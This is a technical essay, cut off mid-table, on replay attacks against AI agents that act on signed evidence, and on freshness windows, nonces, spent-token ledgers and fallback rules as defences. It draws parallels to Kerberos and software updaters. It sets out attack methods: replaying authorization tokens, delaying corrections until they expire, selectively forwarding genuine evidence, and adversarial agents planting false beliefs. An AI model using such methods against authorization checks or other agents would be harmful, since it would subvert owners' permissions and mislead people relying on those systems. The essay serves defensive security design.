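# Replay attacks on evidence-based AI systems and freshness windows as a defence

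## Evidence, replay and the freshness window

In a replay attack, someone resends a genuine message, unaltered, to get an effect it should no longer have. Suppose a company's AI agent requires a signed result from the company's permissions service before sharing documents with outsiders. At 10:07 the service signs a result allowing the budget file to be shared with a contractor. At 10:08 the file's owner withdraws permission. At 10:10 someone who kept a copy of the 10:07 result presents it to the program that checks evidence for the agent. The signature is valid and the text is unchanged, so if the program checks nothing else, the agent shares the file.

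Replay attacks are older than language models. In its glossary entry for *replay attack*, NIST, the US standards institute, describes an attacker who records login or access-control data in transit and resends it later to gain access or cause some other "unauthorized effect". In AI systems, that effect can be an action or a change in what the system has on record as true.

### Systems that wait for evidence

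In an evidence-based AI system, a component outside the language model checks evidence and decides whether a stored belief may change or an action may proceed. The model can generate arguments and proposals, but it cannot change the belief or approve the action. The evidence arrives as evidence tokens, which are checkable records, such as signed tool outputs, that the system accepts as reasons for a change or action.

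*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) applies the idea to groups of language models that discuss a question and tend to give in to one another. A program called the router stores the official probabilities. In each round it collects the tokens in the incoming messages, discards those that fail validation, finds which of the rules published beforehand applies, and computes the new probabilities. If no rule applies, it uses a fallback rule for rounds without acceptable evidence. In the paper's worked example, the router initially assigns a news claim a 0.6 probability of being true. A peer then sends a message, with no token attached, that everyone agrees the claim is false. The fallback moves the probability slightly towards 0.5, to 0.59. A validated token against the claim then lowers it to about 0.265, and the system's answer changes.

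Other designs guard actions. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, a preprint of August 2026, a layer between the model and its tools checks an authorization token before a tool call runs. It verifies a cryptographic checksum made with a secret key, then confirms that the token covers the tool and target and has not expired or been used before. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) puts the checker at the end of a task, where an agent may declare itself finished only if receipts from its tool calls meet requirements that the agent did not write. According to the paper, the certificate shows that the record of tool calls supports the answer, but the answer may still be false. This limit applies to every system of this kind.

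### Replay, forgery, injection and honest error

Alqithami defines a forgery as an artifact that the validity check accepts as authentic even though it lacks the required origin or authorization. An attacker would need the service's key or a flaw in the check to forge the permission result, but only a copy of the result to replay it. Stronger cryptography alone therefore does not prevent replay.

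Prompt injection targets the language model by hiding instructions in content it will read, such as a line on a web page telling the agent to mail out a file. A replayed result contains no such line. According to *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), injection and tool poisoning introduce or modify adversarial content, while replay leaves the content unchanged and breaks the link between a result and the situation in which it was valid. *TRAP* also notes that this can happen without an attacker, since a faulty cache or recovery routine can give an old result to a new task. The agent then receives the same bytes as it would in an attack. The paper's benchmark, ReplayBench, produces such mix-ups on purpose.

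Evidence can also be authentic but false. If a bug makes the permissions service sign "may be shared" for a file that nobody released, the result is wrong from the start, so limiting its age won't catch the error. Alqithami classifies this as a problem of semantic integrity, separate from forgery. True evidence can still mislead when someone mistakes a narrow result for a broad one. For example, Dykstra (2026) notes in *Accountable partial understanding* that a passing test is evidence only of the behaviour it exercises.

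The attacker who matters most for freshness windows is the replay-only adversary, who can retransmit existing evidence but cannot forge it, alter it or obtain new valid evidence. The last restriction is a strong assumption. As Alqithami observes, an attacker can obtain a genuinely signed output and transmit it for the first time without forging anything, and messages to an agent can influence which queries it runs and therefore which genuine tokens are created. An age limit gives much less protection against such an attacker because the tokens are new.

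### An age limit

A signature check computes whether a message, a signature and a key match, so three inputs that pass today will also pass next month. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) shows this with a signed report on a computer's state. A byte-identical copy of the report, sent into a session it did not belong to, still passed a checker that examined only signature and content.

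The budget-file problem also occurs in web security, in almost the same form. A browser may ask a server whether a website's certificate is still valid, and the server signs its reply. Ito, Wilson and colleagues warn in *RFC 9919*, an internet standard for such replies, that an attacker can replay an old "good" reply after the issuer has revoked the certificate. Their main remedy is to limit how long each reply is valid.

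The freshness window, written Δ, is the greatest age at which a system still accepts evidence, counted from the authenticated issue time, that is, from a time stamp which the signature covers and which nobody can therefore change unnoticed. Alqithami states the condition for a token τ at time *t* as

0 ≤ *t* − Time(τ) ≤ Δ.

In this example, Δ is 300 seconds, the value that *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* uses for records in an agent's memory. Three tokens about the budget file arrive at 10:10:00.

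| Issue time in the token | *t* − issue time | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10:07:00 | 180 s | accepted |
| 10:02:00 | 480 s | rejected as expired |
| 10:10:03 | −3 s | rejected as dated in the future |

The left-hand inequality looks like a formality but does real work. Without it, a token with a stamp one hour ahead would pass for an hour and five minutes. In practice clocks disagree a little, so the memory system just mentioned tolerates stamps up to 5 seconds ahead and would let the third token in. The price is small: a record whose stamp runs 5 seconds fast stays usable for 305 seconds after its creation instead of 300. (A badly wrong clock is another matter, since it can make the checker accept old evidence or refuse new.)

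The accepted token in the table is the one from the opening example, and its claim has been false since 10:08. It is stale evidence, which is genuine but no longer describes the present. Expired evidence is evidence older than the window, whether or not the fact has changed. If the owner had never withdrawn the permission, the 10:02 token would be expired but still correct. Evidence can have either property without the other because expiry depends only on age, while a fact can change at any time.

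The freshness window limits how long a withdrawn permission remains usable. The 10:07 token fails after 10:12, so the permission remains usable for four minutes after its withdrawal. With a correct clock, the worst case is a withdrawal immediately after issue, which leaves the permission usable for Δ. A shorter window reduces that exposure, but the system must then obtain new evidence more often and will use its fallback in more rounds when none arrives.

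### Observation, signing, delivery

Each token has three relevant times, rather than the single one used so far: when the fact was observed, when the issuer signed the statement, and when the checker received it. Replay lengthens the gap between signing and receipt. A long gap between observation and signing is a separate problem that is harder to notice.

In Ito and colleagues' paper, the signed reply records the times in separate fields. The thisUpdate field gives the time when the certificate's status was known to be correct, and producedAt gives the time of signing. In their example both are 01:00 on 19 March 2023, and the client fetches the reply at 01:00 on 20 March. The reply is then a day old but still acceptable, because a third field, nextUpdate, sets its limit at 01:00 on 21 March. Here the issuer writes the window into the evidence, whereas in Alqithami's scheme the receiver's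 rules set Δ. With a two-day window, an attacker could keep using a "good" reply for most of two days if it was signed just before a revocation.

Suppose the permissions service caches its lookups. It reads the permission at 10:02 and stores the answer. The owner withdraws the permission at 10:08. At 10:09:30 a request comes in, and the service signs the stored answer with the current time. At 10:10 the signature is only 30 seconds old, so the token passes the freshness check. The observation behind it is 480 seconds old and would have failed. A replay-only adversary has no key, so it cannot make an old observation look fresh by signing it again, but an honest service with a careless cache can do this for the adversary by mistake.

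The remedy is to include the time of observation in the signed data and check it as well. *RFC 9334*, a 2023 document on remote attestation from the internet standards body IETF, describes both checks. In attestation, a device produces signed evidence about its own state. The verifier subtracts the time at which the device generated the evidence from its own current time and compares the difference with a threshold. If it trusts the device's statement of when the underlying value arose, it checks that time in the same way.

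The document also covers the case in which the two sides share no clock. The verifier sends an unpredictable number and times the reply on its own clock. The device reports, by its own clock, how old the value was when it created the evidence. These two durations add up to an upper bound on the value's age, because the device cannot have created evidence containing the number before the verifier sent it. If the reply takes 2 seconds and the value was 450 seconds old at signing, the bound is 452 seconds, so a verifier with a 300-second limit rejects the value even though the reply is new. The bound is valid only if the device reports the 450 seconds accurately.

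### Other ways to recognise old evidence

The unpredictable number in that exchange is a nonce, a value sent with a request that the reply must contain to show it was made after the request. According to NIST's glossary entry *nonce*, its usual purpose is to guarantee "live data rather than replayed data". Using a nonce doesn't require synchronized clocks, but it does require an extra exchange of messages, and a server that signs its replies in advance cannot include a number it has not yet received.

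Counters and version numbers establish freshness by order instead of time. The checker stores the last number it accepted and rejects any record with an earlier one, however recent the record is. *PACE* (2026), a design for agents that use tools, combines a sequence number with a reference to the current state of the system, and also records a decision for each attempt. The recorded decision is needed because a blocked or cancelled attempt leaves the state unchanged, so a check that only compared states would accept the old authorization again.

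Context binding ties evidence to the task, object or request for which it was produced, so that a result about the budget file cannot be used to release the payroll file. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) formally requires that a proof generated under one context must not verify under another. The paper acknowledges that binding at authorization does not stop the context from changing before the action runs.

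A spent-token ledger records used evidence so that the same item cannot count twice. Several papers also call the unique number inside a single-use token a nonce, though nobody sent it as a challenge. The number must be inside the signed or proven part of the evidence, since otherwise an attacker could attach a new number to old evidence. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* reports a test in which 452 tokens were presented a second time, immediately after first use, and the paper's checker rejected them all. The paper adds that the test covers one running process and leaves out other sessions and restarts, where one would expect a ledger held in memory to fail. A freshness window keeps the ledger smaller, because the system can delete a token's record once the token is too old to be accepted.

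### What a second use does to a belief

Using the same evidence twice can repeat an action, such as sending a payment. The harm to a belief is less obvious and takes a little arithmetic to show. If *p* is the probability of a claim, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and its log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.6 gives odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and, with natural logarithms, log-odds of about 0.41.

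In Alqithami's example, a valid token in favour of the news claim multiplies the odds by 4. One token raises them from 1.5 to 6, a probability of about 0.86. If the router accepts the same token again in the next round, the odds rise to 24 and the probability to about 0.96. Each use adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to the log-odds, which rise from 0.41 to 1.79 and then to 3.18, limited only by the number of times the router accepts the token.

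Two independent fact-checks might justify the second step, but the same fact-check sent twice does not, even though both copies can be authentic, true and well inside the window. Alqithami says that freshness does not prevent this double counting, and lists what would: removing duplicates, an update rule whose second application changes nothing, or an authenticated spent-token ledger.

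## A belief revision contract after the last evidence has expired

In Alqithami's system, the rules published beforehand, including the fallback, form a contract. Suppose the newest token the router has received dates from time *s* and nothing newer arrives. After *s* + Δ, the router rejects every copy of that token, so replay can no longer change a belief. But the router keeps the probability it held after accepting the last copy and applies its fallback to that probability in every later round.

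### No evidence and old evidence

Alqithami proves (Theorem 18) that a system's top answer, the one with the highest probability, cannot change if the system never holds a valid token. The theorem assumes that the adversary can only replay tokens and that honest agents and their environment produce no valid ones, so the adversary has none to replay. The first round therefore contains no valid token, and the router uses its fallback, which keeps the top answer. The same reasoning applies to every later round. If the fallback also never raises the highest probability, the agents cannot become more confident either.

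A single old token breaks this argument. In Alqithami's news example, a fact-check against the claim divided its odds of being true by 4, lowering the probability from 0.59 to 0.265. Suppose that fact-check is new in round 1 and the freshness window is one round. If someone sends it again in round 2, it is one round old and still passes, so the probability falls to 0.083 unless the router recognises the duplicate. From round 3 on, every copy is too old to pass. Alqithami's example ends with the first use of the fact-check. The second use and the later figures for this claim are calculated from his update rules, and he does not report them.

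From round 3, this system behaves exactly like the empty one. It falls back in every round, and no available message can change its top answer. But that answer is now "false", so if the claim is true, the protection against peer pressure keeps the error in place. Alqithami acknowledges the related limitation that an overly restrictive contract can permanently retain a wrong initial answer.

### Skeptical dilution

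The fallback in this example is skeptical dilution, which mixes the current belief with a uniform one that gives every answer the same probability. If *b* is the current belief, *u* the uniform belief and λ the share of *u* in the mixture (at least 0 and less than 1), the new belief is

*b*′ = (1 − λ)*b* + λ*u*.

Subtracting *u* from both sides gives *b*′ − *u* = (1 − λ)(*b* − *u*), so each round multiplies the distance from the uniform belief by 1 − λ. After *t* rounds, by Alqithami's Lemma 1,

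*b*ₜ = (1 − λ)ᵗ *b*₀ + (1 − (1 − λ)ᵗ) *u*.

With two possible answers and λ = 0.1, the probability of "true" after *t* silent rounds is 0.5 + 0.9ᵗ(*p*₀ − 0.5). Since 0.9ᵗ is always positive, a probability that starts below 0.5 stays below it. Ten silent rounds raise a probability of 0.083 to 0.354, and a thousand would bring it very close to 0.5, but the system would still answer "false".

Dilution does matter once new evidence arrives. The next table, again calculated from Alqithami's rules, follows two beliefs through a silence. The first is the one the replay pushed down to 0.083. The second is at 0.95 because several independent, correct fact-checks supported a true claim before they expired. At the end of the silence, each belief is updated with one fresh token that points the other way.

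| Silent rounds | Belief lowered by replay | After one supporting token | Well-supported belief | After one contradicting token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.265 | 0.950 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.226 | 0.539 | 0.795 | 0.493 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.687 | 0.657 | 0.324 |
| 20 | 0.449 | 0.765 | 0.555 | 0.238 |

The top row also gives the outcome without dilution, since an undiluted belief is the same after twenty silent rounds as after none. Without dilution, one supporting token leaves the replayed error on top (0.265), but after ten rounds of dilution the same token corrects it (0.687). Dilution also makes the well-supported belief easier to overturn. After ten silent rounds, a single contradicting token lowers it to 0.324, compared with 0.826 without dilution. Skeptical dilution cannot protect the well-supported belief because it uses only the current probabilities, which don't show how they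 arose.

After five silent rounds, even a belief that started at 0 or 1 lies between 0.205 and 0.795. A token that multiplies or divides the odds by 4 can then decide the top answer, whatever the earlier evidence was. The rule counts rounds, so ten rounds in a minute weaken a belief as much as ten in a month. λ is a setting of the contract, not a decay rate taken from a model of how quickly the fact changes.

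Alqithami varied λ from 0 to 0.4 in simulations with 20 agents, ten rounds and no evidence. No run at any setting, including λ = 0, ended with all agents wrong and at least 90% confident. In his comparison system, where agents pooled their neighbours' beliefs and sharpened the result, 48.8% of 500 runs ended this way when every agent was connected to every other. So the protection against runaway agreement comes from ignoring messages without evidence and doesn't require dilution. He recommends treating λ as a "governance parameter", but because no evidence ever arrives in the simulations, they don't show what value to choose for the situation in the table.

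### Withheld corrections

In the cases so far, evidence has stopped arriving by accident. Alqithami also defines an omission and delay adversary, who withholds evidence, delays it or forwards only some of it. Such an adversary can combine replay with blocking.

While the old fact-check is still inside its window, the adversary may not have to block anything. Alqithami's example contract applies only the highest-priority rule in each round, and contradicting evidence has priority over supporting evidence. If the replayed fact-check and a fresh correction reach the router together, the router acts only on the fact-check. But the correction was issued later, so it is still usable after the fact-check expires, and any peer who kept a copy can present it then. After the fact-check expires, the adversary therefore has to keep corrections from reaching the router.

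An adversary can block a correction just by delaying it for longer than the freshness window Δ. The correction has then expired by the time it arrives, and the router rejects it even if it is true. A shorter window therefore gives the adversary less time to replay the fact-check, but it also reduces the delay needed to block a correction. Software updaters can suffer from the same kind of blocking, which leaves a computer on an old version. In the news example, the answer stays "false" for as long as the blocking lasts, with or without dilution.

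Selective forwarding can reverse a conclusion as well as prolong an error. Suppose there are five different fact-checks of the claim, three in favour and two against, all genuine and recent. If they arrive one per round and each counts once, they raise the probability from its initial 0.6 to 0.857. If a relay passes on only the two against, the probability falls to 0.086. Every token the router receives is fresh and none appears twice, so neither an age limit nor a spent-token ledger would detect the attack. *Lying with Truths* (2026) formalises such attacks on language-model agents. Each fragment of evidence must agree with the facts when checked alone, and the attack succeeds if the whole selection makes a fabricated hypothesis more credible than the true one. The paper also distinguishes agents that deceive deliberately from those that pass on a false conclusion they believe.

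Dilution helps an adversary who controls delivery. The adversary can hold back all evidence for five rounds and then let through one genuine, recent token against the claim. That token will overturn even a belief of 0.95, which would have survived it without dilution. The attack is harder in a network with several independent routes to each agent, because the adversary has to control all of them.

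### Evidence that expires on the way

A short window can exclude evidence even when nobody interferes. Alqithami analyses a network that uses flooding, in which every agent sends all its tokens to its neighbours in every round. His theorems determine which tokens have reached which agent by a given round. They assume that no token expires in the meantime, and he states that they do not directly cover expiry.

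To add an age limit to the model, let the source hold a new token with age 0 at the start of round 0. The source's neighbours receive it in that round, and agents *d* links away receive it in round *d* − 1, when its age is *d* − 1. The token passes the freshness check only if *d* − 1 ≤ Δ, so agents more than Δ + 1 links from the source never receive it in time. On a ring of 20 agents with a window of three rounds, the 8 agents within four links of the source can use the token, and the other 11 receive only expired copies.

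Delay uses up the same allowance as distance. If a slow or hostile relay on the only route holds the token for *h* rounds, the condition becomes *d* + *h* ≤ Δ + 1, so a two-round delay reduces the token's reach by two links.

Flooding also delivers duplicate tokens without an attacker, especially to agents near the source. Agents send everything they hold in every round, so a neighbour of the source receives the token in all four rounds of its lifetime, while an agent four links away receives it once. A router that counted each arrival would multiply the neighbour's odds by 256 and the distant agent's by 4.

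Real messages travel at irregular times. In gossip protocols, agents pass updates to neighbours at random times, and researchers measure how many versions an agent's information lags behind the source. Yates (2021), in *The Age of Gossip in Networks*, showed that the average lag grows with the logarithm of the number of agents when everyone can contact everyone at equal rates. On a ring, it grows with the square root of that number, according to *Network Connectivity–Information Freshness Tradeoff in Information Dissemination Over Networks* (Srivastava and Ulukus, 2024), which studies networks with connectivity between these two cases. At those rates, increasing the number of agents from 100 to 10,000 roughly doubles the lag in the first case and multiplies it by ten in the second. The measure counts missed versions, not seconds, so it doesn't give a value for Δ, but it suggests that a window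 that suits a small ring may be much too short for a large one.

Checkers can also miss valid evidence. In another of Alqithami's simulations, the router has a fixed probability of failing to recognise a valid token in each round. The token stays valid for the whole run, so a miss only delays the correction. With a three-round window, the router would have four chances to recognise the token. If it missed 80% of the time, the token would expire unrecognised in about 41% of cases (0.8⁴).

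### Keeping, diluting, restoring or suspending

A system with no acceptable evidence can keep its belief, dilute it, return to the belief it held before the expired evidence, or suspend action and ask for newer evidence. Alqithami's scheme, PBRC, leaves the choice of fallback to whoever writes the contract. His guarantees require only that the fallback leave the top answer unchanged and never raise the highest probability. Keeping the belief and diluting it both meet these conditions, and keeping it is the same as dilution with λ = 0.

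In his experiments with language models, a model answered 72.4% of 3,000 question instances correctly on its own and 69.8% after hearing from peers and reflecting. The questions came from KAIROS, a benchmark of peer pressure. A rule that kept the original answer whenever there was no validated evidence blocked all 697 changes, of which 327 would have made a right answer wrong and 249 a wrong answer right. Blocking the changes gave higher accuracy because the peers did more harm than good, and would have given lower accuracy with better peers.

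A second test, on 200 scientific claims, shows how much the fallback can matter even when evidence is available. The evidence check accepted 51 updates and left the other 149 to the fallback. When the fallback kept the model's original answer, 53.0% of the final answers were correct. Alqithami then changed only the fallback, so that it returned the answer the model gave under pressure from several persuasive messages, and accuracy fell to 29.5%. He ran both tests on his own scheme, and neither included evidence expiring during a long silence. The results support keeping an answer during a silence over letting the most insistent peers decide it, but they provide little evidence on whether keeping an answer is better than diluting it.

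Of the four responses, only restoring the earlier belief undoes the effect of the replay. In the news example, it would return the probability from 0.083 to 0.59. Recomputing the belief from the currently acceptable evidence should give the same result. A language model does something similar when it answers from a conversation with the misleading messages removed. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) reports a meeting-scheduling task in which adversarial agents falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases where an agent had accepted the claim, the researchers asked the agent again. It gave the false answer 58% of the time with the complete conversation and 2% of the time after they removed selected messages. However, removing a cause does not always remove its effect. In a separate task, where adversaries had steered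 agents towards less rewarding assignments, removal only reduced repetition of the original choice from 82% to 60%.

Silencing the source alone achieves much less. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which some language-model agents promoted invented claims to others through messages and web articles. When the promoters stopped, acceptance among the remaining agents barely declined. Those agents kept their private memories, the old articles remained available, and agents who believed a claim continued to publish articles supporting it. Acceptance also stayed high when the researchers prevented honest agents from publishing. The study doesn't test a freshness window, since its agents check no tokens and their articles never expire. But it suggests that language-model agents, left to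 themselves, probably wouldn't drop a claim because its promoters had stopped promoting it.

PBRC cannot use restoration as its ordinary fallback. Alqithami proves that if messages without evidence are never to change the top answer, the fallback in rounds without evidence must keep that answer, and going from 0.083 back to 0.59 changes it. A designer could instead promise only that messages without evidence can't change the answer, while allowing the expiry of its evidence to do so. The router would then need to record which tokens each belief depends on, and Alqithami says that expiry and revocation still need formal treatment. His reference router already logs the data for such a record, since it keeps the full messages and the beliefs before and after each step. Many agents keep less. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's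 summary can keep a conclusion but drop the observations behind it, which leaves the agent unable to reconsider those observations.

One of the comparison methods in Alqithami's simulations comes close to restoration. It recalculates each belief from the agent's starting log-odds and the distinct tokens received so far, so a second copy of a token has no effect. If it also dropped expired tokens, the belief would return to its starting point when the last one expired. Tokens in that experiment never expire, so he did not test this.

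Restoration can bring back a wrong answer, because expired evidence is often still correct. Suppose three independent, accurate fact-checks raised the belief in a true claim from 0.23 to 0.95. When they expire, restoration returns the belief to 0.23, even though the claim hasn't changed. Ten rounds of dilution would have left it at 0.657. An adversary could cause the drop to 0.23 by blocking renewals, without replaying anything. Restoration therefore makes sense mainly where the system can count on renewing its evidence or has a specific reason to distrust the expired token.

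A middle course is to mark the belief as doubtful but leave its value unchanged. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, do this for an agent's long-term memory. They build on truth maintenance systems, programs dating from the late 1970s onwards that record the reasons for each conclusion and withdraw it when a reason fails. If the agent learns that a hotel is sold out, PACMI marks the old record of free rooms as superseded and the claim that depends on it as needing verification, but deletes neither. On the team's own benchmark of 300 questions, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 when PACMI stopped marking dependent records as doubtful, but the difference was not statistically significant. The benchmark also supplied the links between records, so PACMI did not have to find them. PACMI acts only when new evidence arrives, so it would need expiry as a second trigger to mark beliefs as doubtful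 during a silence.

The last response is to suspend action on a doubtful belief and request new evidence. Alqithami mentions deferral and tool calls as possible reactions to evidence that fits no rule, but says they require extensions to PBRC, which can currently only hold or dilute the belief. Dilution could supply part of the mechanism. If a system may act on "false" only while that answer has a probability of at least 0.8, it stops acting on the replayed belief in the fourth silent round, when the probability, initially 0.917, drops below the threshold. The wrong answer remains on record. The same threshold would suspend action on the well-supported belief of 0.95 in the fourth round, and an adversary who can block the requested evidence can prolong the suspension indefinitely. Such a delay is tolerable when labelling a news story, but when an agent has to shut a valve or renew a patient's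 prescription, inaction can do as much damage as acting on the wrong belief, so the contract has to specify in advance who decides when no evidence comes.

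## Kerberos and The Update Framework: wrong clocks and blocked updates

A freshness window limits replay to Δ only if the issuer's and checker's clocks agree, and Alqithami's theorems assume an authenticated time. The window also needs a supply of new evidence. Without it, a checker that has rejected the old evidence can only fall back. Security engineers faced both problems long before language-model agents existed. Kerberos, a network login system from MIT, depends on clocks that roughly agree. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software updaters, assumes that an attacker may control everything the updater downloads.

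### Time stamps in Kerberos

Kerberos descends from a protocol that Needham and Schroeder published in 1978. In that protocol a central server gives two parties a shared session key, and the parties then use a challenge and a response to prove that they hold it. In 1981 Denning and Sacco pointed out that the message delivering the key never expired. An attacker who had obtained an old session key could resend the message that first delivered it, and the recipient would start using the compromised key again. They proposed that the server put its current time *T* into the message and that the recipient accept it only if

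|Clock − *T*| < Δt₁ + Δt₂.

Clock is the recipient's local time, Δt₁ allows for the normal difference between the two clocks, and Δt₂ allows for the expected network delay. If the clocks may differ by 60 seconds and delivery may take 5 seconds, the recipient accepts a message whose timestamp is 64 seconds behind its own clock and rejects one that is 66 seconds behind.

Alqithami's Δ is a chosen limit on the age of evidence. Denning and Sacco derived their limit from errors that honest parties cannot avoid, so any tighter limit would sometimes reject an honest message. Their condition also accepts messages with future timestamps, because it uses the absolute difference between the timestamp and the receiver's clock.

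*Kerberos V5* (Neuman, 2005) describes how the protocol uses time stamps today. A client first obtains a ticket for a server. The ticket contains the client's identity and a session key, encrypted so that only Kerberos and that server can read them, and the client can use it repeatedly until it expires. Because anyone on the network can copy a ticket, the client also sends an authenticator with each request. The authenticator contains the client's name and the current time, encrypted with the session key. The server decrypts the ticket to get the session key, uses that key to decrypt the authenticator, and compares the time in it with its own clock. It refuses the request if the two differ by more than the permitted clock skew, usually about five minutes. MIT's *Clock Skew* gives 300 seconds as the default in MIT's own software.

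An attacker who copies a ticket and its authenticator has those five minutes to resend both. The standard therefore requires the server to keep a replay cache, unless it has another suitable defence. The cache, a spent-token ledger for authenticators, stores the client and server names and the time to the microsecond, and the server refuses any authenticator that matches an entry. If an honest client with a coarse clock puts the same time on two requests, the server refuses the second as a replay. A client that gets no reply must either retry with a new authenticator or rely on the server to recognise the duplicate and repeat its first reply.

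### How long a server must remember

As with any spent-token ledger, the server can delete an entry once the authenticator is too old to pass the time check. An authenticator stamped 10:00 is too old after 10:05 on the server's clock. An IETF draft describes servers that reject authenticators from too far in the past or future before consulting the cache. With 100 requests a second and accurate clocks, such a cache levels off at about 30,000 entries instead of growing for as long as the server runs.

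The deletion time has to depend on the stamp, not the time of arrival. Suppose the client's clock is four minutes fast. A request that arrives at 10:00 on the server's clock is stamped 10:04, which is within the permitted skew, and the time check will accept copies of it until 10:09. If the server deleted every cache entry five minutes after arrival, this one would be gone at 10:05, leaving four minutes for a replay. In the worst case, the stamp is five minutes ahead and the server has to keep the entry for ten minutes.

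If a restart wipes the cache, an attacker can also replay any recent ticket and authenticator recorded before the crash, because the server has no record of having seen them. Neuman requires such a server to reject all requests until "the clock skew interval has passed". If that means five minutes, the wait can be too short. In the example with the fast clock, a server that crashes, restarts at 10:01 and resumes service at 10:06 will still accept the authenticator stamped 10:04. The safe wait is the greatest permitted age plus the greatest permitted lead, which is ten minutes for Kerberos with its default setting and would be 305 seconds for the agent memory with a 5-second tolerance.

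An evidence checker that keeps its ledger in memory can likewise refuse all evidence for a full window after each restart, or write the ledger to disk before acting on a token. *Replay Prevention in Authentication Systems* calls it "rather tricky" to keep a ledger consistent when several programs share it, particularly if a server can crash and restart in less time than the clock tolerance. The Kerberos standard requires servers that share an identity to share their replay cache too, unless the application makes the cache unnecessary. Five copies of an evidence checker with separate ledgers would accept the same token five times.

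These calculations assume the server's clock never goes back. If someone sets it back by ten minutes, authenticators whose entries the server has already deleted will pass the time check again.

### The case against time stamps

*Limitations of the Kerberos Authentication System* (Bellovin and Merritt, 1990) describes the protocol's reliance on authenticators to stop replay as its most serious weakness. Supporters of Kerberos had argued that a replay within five minutes was unlikely. Bellovin and Merritt answered that an intruder would have the attack software ready before capturing anything. In their example, a user logs in, reads a few messages and logs out. Even that short session exposes several valuable tickets, including the one that gives access to the user's home directory, and five minutes is ample time to use them.

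They didn't think the replay cache was practical. The original Kerberos design had required one, but nobody had implemented it. Unix servers usually started a separate process for each connection, and those processes had no shared memory for a common list. This objection applies more to the software of 1990 than to the idea, and the 2005 standard requires the cache in ordinary cases.

Bellovin and Merritt's objection to the clocks has held up better. Many computers set their clocks from network messages that anyone could fake, and an attacker who sets a server's clock back can get it to accept an old authenticator. Radio time signals were no safer, because a weak transmitter in the right place could drown out the real one. Bellovin and Merritt concluded that Kerberos needs trust among four parties: the client, the server, the authentication server and the time server. An AI system with a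 freshness window must also trust its time source, although a description of its signatures and keys may not mention that source.

Bellovin and Merritt preferred a challenge. The server would encrypt a nonce with the session key, and the client would prove that it held the key by returning some function of the nonce. This requires extra messages, as any nonce does, and the server has to remember which challenges are still open. They admitted that this could be as complicated as keeping a replay cache. Losing the stored data is safer with challenges but more disruptive. The server cannot complete a login without its list of open challenges, whereas a server that uses time stamps can carry on without its cache, with weaker security.

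In *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces*, Neuman and Stubblebine (1993) argued that time stamps are necessary when a client authenticates repeatedly without going back to the authentication server each time. Their argument holds for the ticket, which needs an expiry date because the client reuses it. It is less convincing for the authenticator, because Bellovin and Merritt's scheme would also have let the client reuse its ticket, answering a new challenge each time.

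The 2005 standard accommodates both positions. It lets a server issue its own challenge instead of keeping a cache, and it requires any protocol that sets clocks over the network to be secure against attackers. It also lets clients correct for a wrong clock. When a client requests a ticket, the reply contains the authentication server's time and the client's nonce, which lets the client check that the time is current. The client can store the difference from its own clock and apply it when it stamps later messages. It must not reset the computer's clock from the reply, because a dishonest user could work with an attacker to fabricate the reply.

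### A message from a fast clock

Gong described a further problem in 1992. If the sender's clock is ahead, the timestamp on its message lies in the future. An attacker can intercept the message, hold it until the receiver's clock reaches the timestamp, and then deliver it. Correcting the sender's clock after the message is sent doesn't help, because the message's timestamp cannot change. A replay cache doesn't help either, because the receiver hasn't seen the message before.

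In the budget-file example, suppose the permissions service's clock is 20 minutes fast and the checker's is right. At 10:07 the service signs the permission and stamps it 10:27. The owner withdraws the permission at 10:08, and at 10:15 an administrator notices the wrong clock and corrects it. The checker refuses the signed permission before 10:27, because it is dated in the future, but accepts it from 10:27 to 10:32. The permission is therefore usable as late as 24 minutes after its withdrawal, instead of four.

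Let *e* be the issuer's clock error at signing minus the checker's clock error at checking, where a fast clock has a positive error. The checker computes an age equal to the real age minus *e*, so the acceptance condition admits evidence whose real age is between *e* and Δ + *e*. The table applies this rule to a 300-second window with no tolerance for future timestamps.

| Clock difference *e* | Real ages the checker accepts |
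|---|---|
| −400 s | none |
| −200 s | 0 to 100 s |
| 0 | 0 to 300 s |
| +200 s | 200 to 500 s |
| +1,200 s | 1,200 to 1,500 s |

A clock error therefore shifts the window without widening it, but the maximum accepted age still increases by the full error. Rejecting future timestamps only delays the use of a token from a fast clock. A checker could record the number of every future-dated token it sees and permanently refuse that token, but an attacker can get around this too by intercepting the token before it reaches the checker.

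A designer who wants a real limit of 300 seconds must therefore set Δ to 300 seconds minus the largest plausible clock difference. If the clocks may differ by 60 seconds either way, Δ must be 240 seconds. Genuine evidence then expires after 180 seconds when the issuer's clock is 60 seconds slow. Subtracting a very large clock error would leave no window, so large errors require a secured time source or a nonce, as in the attestation exchange where the verifier times the reply on its own clock.

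### Freeze and rollback

Even with perfect clocks, a checker cannot accept evidence that never arrives. Software updaters face this problem. An updater regularly downloads signed metadata files that describe the current versions of the software. Someone who controls the network or a mirror (a server that distributes copies of the files) cannot forge the signatures but can serve old metadata in place of new. Work on The Update Framework began in late 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers.

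The Update Framework's specification addresses two such attacks. In a rollback attack, the attacker offers software older than a version the client already knew to be available. According to the project's website, a user who cannot tell that the version is obsolete installs it, and attackers can later exploit its known faults. In an indefinite freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the same outdated metadata, so the client never learns of anything newer.

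Version numbers stop a rollback, because the client rejects any file with a lower number than the highest it has accepted, but they don't stop a freeze. In a freeze, the attacker resends a file with the same number the client has stored, and an honest server would send the same file if no update existed. The client can tell the attacker from an honest server only if the honest server has to send something new even when nothing has changed.

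TUF therefore puts an expiry date on every metadata file and has an automated process repeatedly sign one small file. The next table shows the four main files and their dates in a Thomson Reuters repository as of 9 June 2026 (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

| File | Contents | Re-signing starts | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
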